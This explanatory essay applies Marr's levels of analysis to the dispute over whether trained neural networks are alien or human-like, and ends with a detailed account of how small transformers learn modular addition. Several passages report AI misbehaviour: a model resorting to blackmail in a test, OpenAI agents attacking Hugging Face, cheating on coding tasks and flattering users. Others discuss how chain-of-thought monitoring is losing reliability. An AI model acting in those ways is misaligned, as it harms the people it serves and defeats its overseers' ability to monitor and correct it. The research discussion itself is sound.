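# Marr's Levels of Analysis and the Question of Alien or Human-Like Neural Network Algorithms

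## Marr's three levels, and what it means to match people at one of them

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways to describe any system that processes information, such as a brain, a calculator or a computer program. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level describes the representations the system uses and the steps that turn input into output. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the scheme in *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death. It became standard in cognitive science, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have since adopted it.

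Neural networks learn their procedures from data, and people dispute whether those procedures are alien or human-like. Marr's levels help because the answer can differ from one level to the next. A pocket calculator gives the same sums as an accountant, but its hardware is nothing like the accountant's brain. A claim that a network is human-like must therefore specify the level. A network can also be legible, meaning that people can describe its workings accurately and check the description, without being human-like. Engineers completely understand how general-purpose computers add in binary, for example, but hardly anyone does mental arithmetic that way.

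### The cash register

Marr and Poggio (1976) originally distinguished four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*: the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. They called these levels "nearly independent". Marr (1982) has three levels and explains them using a supermarket cash register.

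The cash register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should change the total. Marr holds that these conditions define addition, so addition is the right thing for the register to compute. This account of what the register computes and why belongs to the computational level, and it stays true however the register works inside.

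The algorithmic level starts with a choice of representation. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. For example, powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal, and powers of two in binary. The procedure for addition also depends on the notation. With decimal numerals, the usual procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry a one whenever a column's sum exceeds nine.

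Gears can carry out that procedure, and so can transistors. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of wires. Marr also gives the example of a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which played tic-tac-toe by a standard method that cannot lose. Philosophers call this multiple realisability: one algorithm can run on many kinds of physical device, just as many algorithms can compute one function. But some algorithms suit one device better than another. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so methods that do many things at once suit brains better.

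### Inside a trained network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit acts on the next. A unit takes the values x₁, x₂, … that reach it, multiplies each by its weight, adds a constant b and passes the total through a simple fixed function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Training usually begins with random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a numerical measure of error, called the training objective, over a large body of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, the main objective is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

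Engineers choose a neural network's units, wiring and objective but not its algorithm, so researchers have to look for the algorithm afterwards. They describe it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input or of the computation, such as an edge in a picture or a carry in a sum. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend using Marr's levels to study the insides of networks, warn that features do not correspond exactly to units, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out an identifiable step in the computation.

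Researchers can test claims about features with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) mentions networks trained on board games whose activations turn out to represent the state of the board. But finding information in the activations does not establish that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing the output. Suppose that a network answers 85 to 37 + 48, and a probe suggests that one pattern of activity represents the carry. Researchers could replace that pattern with the corresponding activity from a sum that needs no carry, such as 31 + 42. If the answer drops to 75, the network was using the pattern as a carry. If it stays at 85, the network was not using the information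 the probe found.

### What belongs to the computational level

Writers who invoke the computational level do not all mean the same thing by it, and at least three readings are in circulation.

On the bare-function reading, which is the leanest, describing a system at this level means saying only which outputs go with which inputs. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, a textbook chapter, describes the level this way, as a rigorous account of input-output mappings.

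The function-and-reason reading adds Marr's "why". Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, argues that the why has a distinct role, which is to explain why this function is appropriate to this task. On his account, the function is appropriate because relations inside the system resemble relations in the world outside. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate this with the part of the brainstem that controls eye position. It receives signals for the eye's velocity and integrates them, summing velocity over time, to produce signals for position. Integration suits the task because the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity, so a circuit that multiplied or factorised the same signals would send the eye to the wrong place.

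Marr's housefly example shows what the reason for a computation adds to a description of the function computed. In his account, one of the fly's control systems takes the direction and angular speed of a small moving patch in view and turns the fly to intercept it. The system's built-in settings are right for another fly a few inches away but wrong for an elephant a hundred yards away, which the fly would fail to intercept even though the system was computing exactly the same function. Someone with only a table of the system's inputs and outputs could not tell that chasing the elephant was a mistake. This reading also has some historical support, since Poggio recalls that an earlier version of the scheme had behaviour as its top level and that Marr insisted on putting computation there instead.

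Ku and colleagues treat the computational level as the problem that shaped the system. For a neural network, people know that problem exactly because they wrote it down as the training objective. This is like explaining an animal by the pressures under which it evolved, and it yields predictions. For example, a system that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which a language model counted letters more accurately when the answer was a commonly written number.

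Suppose a language model answers every two-digit sum correctly. It matches a competent adult on those sums under the bare-function reading, but not under the training-objective reading, since adults did not learn arithmetic by predicting tokens across a vast body of text. The function-and-reason reading is harder to apply. At the till, 85 is the right output for 37 + 48 because of how prices combine, whereas for the model it is right because it tends to follow "37 + 48 =" in writing. Both reasons support the same answer as long as the writing is correct, but if a text is full of a schoolchild's mistakes, good prediction may call for another mistake.

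According to *What is the Relationship Between Biological Brains & AI?*, a slide from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), the computational theory is the same for brains and for AI systems that solve the same problem. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether a given network and a given person are solving the same problem, and the answer can depend on which of the three readings is used.

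All three senses have problems. The training objective describes how a network was trained, and two networks with the same objective can compute different functions. The function alone gives no guidance about untested inputs. As for the reason, Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr was too optimistic in assuming that the relevant facts about the environment are always obvious. Still, function plus reason is closest to what Marr wrote, and "computational level" without qualification is best taken in that sense.

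### Matching over a set of inputs

Even the bare function needs a further qualification, because nobody tests a network on every possible input. Let f be the function that the network computes, h the function that people compute, and D some stated set of inputs. Then f matches h over D when

f(x) = h(x) for every x in D.

The definition doesn't cover inputs outside D. Because people make slips, applying it also requires choosing whether h is the answers they actually give or the answers they would give with care and time. A network might match only one of these.

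Two functions can agree on D and still differ greatly outside it. For example, let h be the addition of two prices in pence, and let f be the output of a broken cash register with only three number wheels, which shows the remainder when the total is divided by 1,000. For 420 and 385, both give 805. For 640 and 385, h gives 1,025 and f gives 25.

Suppose that in this shop 999 pairs of purchases in every 1,000 come to less than 1,000 pence. The two functions then agree on 99.9% of typical inputs. An inspector who checks 100 random purchases has about a 90% chance of seeing no error (0.999 to the power of 100), and even 1,000 checks will find no error 37% of the time. But the errors are systematic, because the register is wrong on every pair that totals 1,000 or more. If the two prices are drawn evenly from 0 to 999, the functions agree on 500,500 of the million possible pairs, about half. If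 the range extends to 9,999, they agree on only about 0.5%. So f matches h over the set of pairs that total less than 1,000, and the 99.9% figure depends on what the shop's customers buy as well as on the register.

The broken register also satisfies all four of Marr's conditions for a fair bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the items or how they are grouped into piles, and returning an item for a refund cancels its purchase. These conditions rule out multiplication, but contrary to what Marr says, they do not single out ordinary addition. A correct account of why a function suits a task can fit more than one function, which is a reason to test the function separately.

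### Same function, same algorithm

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can be equivalent to a mind. Weak equivalence means the two compute the same function. Strong equivalence means they also use the same algorithm, with the same representations and steps, but it doesn't require the same hardware.

At least three methods give 85 for 37 + 48. The first adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 4 + 1 to get 8. The second adds 40 to 37 to get 77, then adds 8. The third looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Over those pairs, the methods are weakly equivalent because they give the same correct answers, so those answers can't be used to tell them apart. They are not strongly equivalent, because they reach the answers through different steps. Only the second method produces 77 along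 the way, and only the first can produce 75 through a forgotten carry.

Marr points out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or deprives them of information, which makes failures useful for telling algorithms apart. He had learnt this from his own work. He and Poggio devised an algorithm for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, but experiments on what people perceive showed that the brain does not use it. A second algorithm matched human perception better. Both algorithms shared the same computational theory, so the first was the wrong model of human vision even though its account of the task was sound.

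Researchers disagree about how far such indirect evidence can go. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on the evidence for weak and strong equivalence, concludes that research into human computational procedures must proceed together with research into the brain processes that realise them. Networks are easier to study in one respect, since a researcher who has the weights can record and alter any unit. The evidence about people is poorer, and a claim that a network shares an algorithm with people can be no firmer than the account of the algorithm people use.

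### Which human standard

There are three such accounts, and "human-like" can refer to any of them.

One candidate for the human algorithm is the procedure that people report. When asked how they reached 85, many adults describe columns and carrying, as they learnt at school. Another candidate is the process that psychologists infer from response times, patterns of error and judgments of similarity, which may differ from the one people report. Ku and colleagues recall a classic finding that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly". Psychologists proposed that memory stores flying with birds in general, so a person has to pass from canary to bird to confirm that a canary can fly. People do not report taking that extra step. Similarly, someone may sincerely say that they carry, while their response times suggest that they retrieve part of the answer from memory.

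The third standard is the brain. The CBMM slide mentions two methods of comparison. Researchers can tabulate how differently a brain region responds to each pair of pictures or sounds, make the same table for a network, and measure how well the tables agree. They can also use regression to predict the brain's responses from the network's activations. Such findings can bear on the algorithmic level because they concern what the system represents, but two systems with similar representations can still differ in the steps that come before and after those representations. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from neural recordings, particularly before one knows what the system needs to represent.

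A network that added column by column would match the method people report using. It might well fail to match their response times, and it might look nothing like their brains.

### Whether the levels come apart

All this assumes that the three levels can be separated, which some neuroscientists doubt. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, the opposing side of a published debate, grants that the separation makes sense for digital computers. A programming course can state the problem of sorting a list and teach several algorithms for it without discussing the hardware. Pillow doubts that brains allow this, and cites the vision scientist Tony Movshon's remark that if the connections *are* the computation, then Marr was simply wrong. Deep learning strengthens this doubt, because a network's architecture and learning rule often determine what it can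 compute. Pillow also finds the number of levels arbitrary. Marr and Poggio had four, Poggio later had seven, and at least one philosopher argues for two for neural systems.

Published attempts to apply the scheme to networks partly support him. Ku and colleagues say that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They list the geometry of a network's representations under implementation, whereas He and colleagues put the geometry of neural populations under the algorithm. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, assign a network's architecture to the implementation level when they analyse a game-playing program that includes the network as one part. When they analyse an image-processing network by itself, they assign the architecture to the algorithmic level and the computer chips to the implementation level. They think the levels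 apply to whatever system one chooses to describe, so they do not regard this shift as a defect, and they think disagreement about where something belongs reveals hidden assumptions.

Bechtel and Shagrir reply that the levels concern different questions, even though an answer at one level constrains the answers at the others. Marr made the same point when he called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Bechtel and Shagrir defend the algorithmic level by pointing to patterns of organisation that do the same job in different materials. For example, two components that suppress each other can form a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has fallen well below that point. Biologists worked this out for networks of genes, but the result holds over a broad range of settings, whatever the two components are.

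Much of Pillow's case also concerns the order of research. He objects to Marr's advice to begin with the theory of the task, and notes that Marr's programme for vision lost out to networks trained on large datasets. He may well be right about that, but researchers who start from the data can still ask whether two systems compute the same function by the same steps.

A practical way to tell whether a description of a trained network is about its algorithm or its implementation is to check whether the description still holds when the weights change. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights, but the network still computes the same thing by the same steps. Retraining the network from another random start changes the weights far more. A description in terms of features and steps that still holds after such changes is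 about the algorithm, while one that mentions unit 412 is about the implementation. The test leaves some cases undecided, such as a network that reaches the right answer only because many small errors happen to cancel for one exact setting of the weights. The weights themselves may then be the shortest account of its steps.

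## The dispute over whether trained networks are alien or human-like

Much of the dispute over whether neural networks are alien is about whether they are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, partly because it would want things that people do not want. Critics reply that networks trained on human writing behave much as humans do. The two sides seldom say which of Marr's levels they mean, and they are often talking about different ones.

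### Predicting drunks without being drunk

In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She has to learn them as individuals rather than rely on a stereotype, just as a language model has to predict particular words in particular contexts. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, they would learn to avoid changes that made her drunk, because a drunk actress would think sloppily and might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. They conclude that predicting many people is different work from being one person, and that a network that learns to predict many people should not by default become much like a human inside.

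People sometimes predict others by becoming like them. Someone may guess what Alice will do when she is angry by feeling a little of her anger. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works because people share the same basic brain structure, so one brain can serve as a template for another. They argue that a language model lacks this shortcut because it begins with nothing in common with the people it has to predict.

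This is a claim about the algorithmic level. It is persuasive about drunkenness because being drunk makes prediction worse, but many human capacities don't have that effect. Adding the numbers, perhaps by the accountant's own method, is a good way to predict what an accountant will write after "37 + 48 =". So the argument gives a reason to doubt that a network takes on the moods and impairments of the people it predicts, but much less reason to doubt that it adds or parses sentences as they do.

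Yudkowsky's earlier version, *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* (2023), relies on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A system that predicts the line from left to right has to factorise 8,633, which is harder. The writer and the predictor compute different functions, so here the difference starts at the computational level. Yudkowsky infers that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking the way humans do, because their task is different from being human and harder.

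One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* objected that human brains also work partly by reducing their errors in predicting the senses, and that perfectly predicting the signals in a retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the idea that a system trained on human text cannot exceed human ability. He agreed that perfectly predicting text is not harder in principle than perfectly predicting sensory signals. His point about ability still holds, but his inference that these systems think in non-human ways then depends mainly on the tasks being different, and different tasks can be solved using many of the same mechanisms.

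### What Pachocki means by "alien"

Jakub Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) brought the word "alien" to the centre of the field because he is the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He uses the word only in the title and in a closing passage about an intellect that exceeds our own. He never defines it, so readers have to infer what he means from the rest of the essay.

Pachocki mainly argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so people cannot assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a human would. His point about origins is about how the network came to be, and does not describe the finished network at any of Marr's levels. His point about generalisation is about the function the network computes on inputs unlike those in training. He illustrates this second point with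 an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

He also writes that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but that the working of the whole evades any description people can fully understand. This claim concerns whether people can understand the network, not whether its algorithm differs from the human one. He describes networks as working through abstract concepts and as able to simulate facets of human behaviour. He holds that it is not safe to assume networks resemble people, which is a weaker claim than saying they do not.

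Soares sometimes uses the word "alien" in a similar way. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he suggested thinking of AIs as more like a strange alien organism than a traditional computer program. He was contrasting AIs with software that engineers wrote line by line, and a human would fall on the same side of that contrast as an AI.

### The case that networks are human-like

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of alien behaviour. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, they distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose stranger drives happen to make it helpful under typical conditions. One could tell the two apart only in unusual cases, and they list some worrying ones, such as Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test.

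*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that every item on the list is distinctly human. The other items include cheating on coding tasks, flattering users, and the chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The paper points out that Hitler was a real person. It adds that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

Both sides can be right about these examples because they compare the network with different things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with an assistant that really wants to help, and a blackmailing assistant does not meet that standard. Barnett and colleagues compare it with the range of things people do, which includes blackmail. Both comparisons concern outputs, so neither establishes how the network produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *What about the experimental result suggesting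 good behaviors correlate?*, where they say the critical question is about the machinery that picks which "mask" to put forward, not about any one mask.

If a network's human-like behaviour is only a mask and no evidence of human-like machinery, then its ugly behaviour is poor evidence of alien machinery. Barnett and colleagues make a related complaint, that a theory on which AIs may always be pretending can accommodate any behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes it without specific evidence. The comparison is fair but limited, because people have long experience of colleagues and their motives and much less of networks. For a network, the specific evidence would have to come from its behaviour in unusual situations or from interventions on its internals.

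A second argument concerns learning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, acts on every weight directly. They think this makes gradient descent more like learning in a brain, and they note that children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably grow up to condemn it. Other critics of Yudkowsky go further and say that brains and language models learn in broadly the same way, mostly by predicting their surroundings and to a lesser extent from reward.

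If this is correct, the two learning processes are alike, but the same learning process can produce different algorithms. Two children with very similar brains may leave the same classroom with different ways of adding 37 and 48. The argument better supports the expectation that a network's behaviour will follow its training data, which is a claim about the network's function rather than its algorithm.

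The evidence closest to the algorithmic level comes from brain recordings. People who think language models are human-like cite dozens of studies in which a model's activations help to predict brain activity in people reading or listening. Sceptics answer that most of these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that a match there is not evidence of similarity in planning, wanting or deliberate reasoning. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* thought it plausible that models and brains mostly represent the same obvious things, but expected the question to need decades of study and better electrodes. The recordings are evidence that models and brains share some representations when processing language, but not that they carry out the same steps.

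### Why a different inside should matter

In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, questions why the dispute should matter. She grants that an AI is not the character it plays, but argues that people need it only to compute nice behaviour. An actress playing a drunk character serves just as well whether or not she is really drunk, provided she never breaks character. Simplicia adds that image generators can do a commissioned artist's job even though they do not work like human artists on the inside. She also cites small networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) by placing numbers on a circle, and get the right answers on sums they never saw in training.

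Doomimir, the pessimist, replies that messier tasks have no unique solution of that kind. He says a function learnt from examples will have "weird squiggles" around certain unusual inputs, which look ordinary to the AI but not to people. His example is adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier. He argues that the squiggles become lethal when a powerful AI optimises over them.

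Simplicia is right that if f(x) = h(x) for every input the system will ever meet, the algorithm makes no difference to those outputs. Doomimir argues that people have confirmed that match only on a tested set D, and that a system searching for the best option will tend to leave D. For example, suppose an AI scores plans and wrongly scores one in 1,000 above every sound plan. If it considers a single plan at random, the chance of meeting such an error is 0.1%. If it draws 1,000 plans independently and carries out the highest-scoring one, the chance that it carries out a bad plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99%.

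The frequency and severity of such errors are empirical questions. One example that the characters in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* argue over is a network trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" matched exactly during training. When researchers moved the coin, the network kept going right. Simplicia notes that placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. Doomimir asks whether she could have identified the failure beforehand, since with a powerful enough system there may be no chance to fix it afterwards.

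Simplicia also cites a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty wrong ones, and asks why mistakes by the people who rate an AI's answers should lead to catastrophe rather than slightly worse performance. But the result holds only if the correct label is more common than the most common wrong one. Random mistakes by raters would meet that condition, but a consistent preference for flattering answers would make the wrong label the most common one on the questions where it misled them.

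Doomimir and Simplicia disagree about what the network will output on untested inputs, and neither's position requires it to think like a person. The algorithm matters because it is evidence about those outputs. An inspector who opened the broken cash register and saw its three number wheels would know where it fails without testing a single purchase. Doomimir would also want to know whether the network contains a search for ways to achieve some goal. He thinks any system doing powerful cognitive work will contain one, while Simplicia regards that as a question for experiment.

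### From prediction to structure

Good prediction does not show whether the predictor works like the thing it predicts. A tide table forecasts high water by adding up regular cycles, without simulating the sea. A programmer can often work out what a short program will print without going through the millions of steps that the processor takes. But someone predicting the output of an adding machine that works column by column may also add column by column.

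Probability theory makes the point exactly. Let H be the hypothesis that a network uses the same algorithm as people, and G the observation that it predicts them well. Then

odds of H after seeing G = odds of H before × P(G | H) / P(G | not H).

If networks with human and non-human algorithms would predict equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, so the dispute depends on the prior odds. Yudkowsky and Soares put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the inner actress to resemble her role. That is reasonable for a claim that all of a network's cognition is human-like, since a great many things would have to match, but less obviously so for a claim about a single operation such as addition, for which only a few efficient methods may exist.

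Shared mistakes normally make it more likely that people and a network use the same algorithm, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. They are weaker evidence for language models, which are trained to predict human text, including its mistakes. In a text full of errors, a model may answer 75 to 37 + 48 whether or not its own calculation omitted the carry. A fairer test would teach people and a network the same artificial sequence, with no human answers to copy, and compare their errors.

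The training objective itself shows why human data fixes the function more directly than the algorithm. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, the standard measure of error is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the token that actually came next. Only the network's outputs appear in the formula. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the training text have the same error, even if one of them works like a person and the other like nothing on Earth.

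The data can still narrow down the algorithm indirectly, though not enough to single out the human one. A table of answers for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, far more than any network could hold, so a network that reliably adds such numbers must use some procedure. Human text is also full of human concepts that help predict it, which is why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks it plausible that language models have many quite human-like representations.

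### Human-like, legible and safe

The dispute conflates whether a network is human-like, whether it is legible, and whether it is safe, but the answers can vary independently. People understand sentences in a human way, but nobody can yet write down the steps. Binary addition in a computer is legible but not human-like. A security analyst may understand every line of a computer virus, but that does not make the virus safe to run.

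Human-like AIs would not necessarily be safe either. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the premise, arguing that one human who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's and would probably be selfish. Carlsmith likewise considers both alien motivations and flawed human-like ones a problem in any system that pursues long-term goals with great force.

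A network can produce text that is easy to read while its internal steps remain obscure. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Pachocki, the company's ability to rely on this is diminishing, in part because newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning down. The written reasoning is in human language and may follow a method that a person would use, but the computation that produces each word needs a separate explanation.

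An accurate description of a trained network's computation could help with safety even if the computation were completely unlike human thought, because researchers could use the description to predict what the network would do in untested situations. A proven resemblance to people could also help by letting observers predict the network as they predict each other, but only in the respects in which the resemblance holds.

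## Modular addition: the right function by an unfamiliar method

Researchers have produced descriptions of this kind for some very small networks, many of which do modular addition. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 mod 12. Simplicia's example in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* comes from this research.

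Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add mod 113. The network is a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind large language models. It takes three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The one with the highest score counts as the network's answer. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

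The tokens contain no information about the numbers they stand for. A person who reads 37 sees a three and a seven, and knows that 37 comes after 36. The network receives each number as one of 113 arbitrary symbols, and it can learn how the symbols are related only from the training answers.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network first represents each number as an angle on each of several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 1, the numbers would run around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so consecutive numbers sit far apart, by about 45° on the first circle and 166° on the last.

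The network then combines the positions of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the position of a + b on the circle without producing a + b as a number. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

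The score depends on the angle between a + b and c, and reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because angles wrap around after a full turn. It adds the scores from all its circles.

The clock face makes a small example, with p = 12 and k = 1. Each hour is 30°, and the cosine and sine are a point's height above the centre and its distance to the right. Nine o'clock is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five o'clock is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. For 9 + 5, the identities give

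cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which is the position of two o'clock. So 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

The right answer leads by only 0.13, but a second circle widens the lead. With k = 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, so neighbouring hours are now nearly opposite. Hour 2 scores 1 again on this circle, but hours 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, hour 2 gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1. With 113 numbers, the lead on any single circle is only about 0.0015, so a network does better with several circles.

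Periodic patterns in the activations suggested this account to Nanda and colleagues, who tested it by intervening on the network. They measured performance by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The researchers also intervened on the 512 units that feed the scores. According to the account, only ten directions in these units' activity matter, a sine and a cosine of w(a + b) for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.

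This is strong evidence about the end of the computation, but the evidence on how the units come to hold the sine and cosine of w(a + b) is weaker. It rests largely on a formula that fits 433 of the 512 units well, and other researchers have since disputed that part of the account.

Early in training, the network got nearly all the training sums right and most of the others wrong, and this lasted for thousands of passes through the data. At around pass 10,000, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation method had been growing since about pass 1,400, while the network's measured performance hardly changed. Training also penalised large weights, which later removed the memorised answers. The network's answers to the training sums therefore stayed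 right while its method changed, so nobody could have detected the change from those answers alone.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why training finds circles at all. It points out that just because sines and cosines can solve the task does not mean training must discover them, and it tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

### The midpoint method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and reported a second one, the pizza, in networks of almost the same design. Their networks added mod 59. Both methods begin by placing numbers on circles. The clock must then multiply values derived from a by values derived from b. A transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much of each token's information passes to the others, can do this because it multiplies quantities computed from the tokens. When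 Zhong and colleagues fixed attention at a constant, the network could only add the two positions and pass the result to its ordinary units.

Adding the positions amounts to finding their midpoint. On a clock face, the pairs 9 and 5, 6 and 8, 3 and 11, and 12 and 2 all sum to 2 mod 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

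In general the midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives w(a + b), whichever end of the line it is on. For 9 and 5 the midpoint is in the direction of seven o'clock, at 210°. Twice that is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The network's units can do the doubling because their fixed function g turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so g(x) + g(−x) is the absolute value |x|, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for each answer c comes out as roughly

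|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, even though the first pair sums to 0 and the second to 2. Extra circles make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on all the others.

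Zhong and colleagues tested the two accounts by deleting all but one circle from each network's stored positions. The network with constant attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and none for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores and the clock formula for 75%. They also measured how scores respond to slight changes in the stored positions. The pizza method adds the positions first, so a change to a's position should have the same effect as the same change to b's. The two effects were nearly identical in the constant-attention network (a similarity of 0.99) and quite different in the other (0.33).

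Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its attention a network could use, from none to all, to find out what determines the method it learns. Networks with little usable attention learned the pizza method and those with plenty learned the clock method, with a fairly sharp change between the two. The change occurred at a higher level of attention in wider networks, where the ordinary units can do more. Some networks may have used one method on some circles and the other on the rest. All the networks in this comparison got every validation sum right, so their answers did not show which method they used.

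Many of the trained networks fit neither description. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers stored numbers on circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

Even the pizza account is incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the units' outputs for every input. In Marr's terms, this established the step's function but not its algorithm. The paper explains the step as a form of numerical integration, in which many units' small contributions add up to a smooth total.

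### Compared with a person who adds and takes the remainder

A person asked to compute 87 + 54 mod 113 would probably add the numbers to get 141, then subtract 113 to get 28. None of these papers tested people, so the comparison here is with the procedure people would report.

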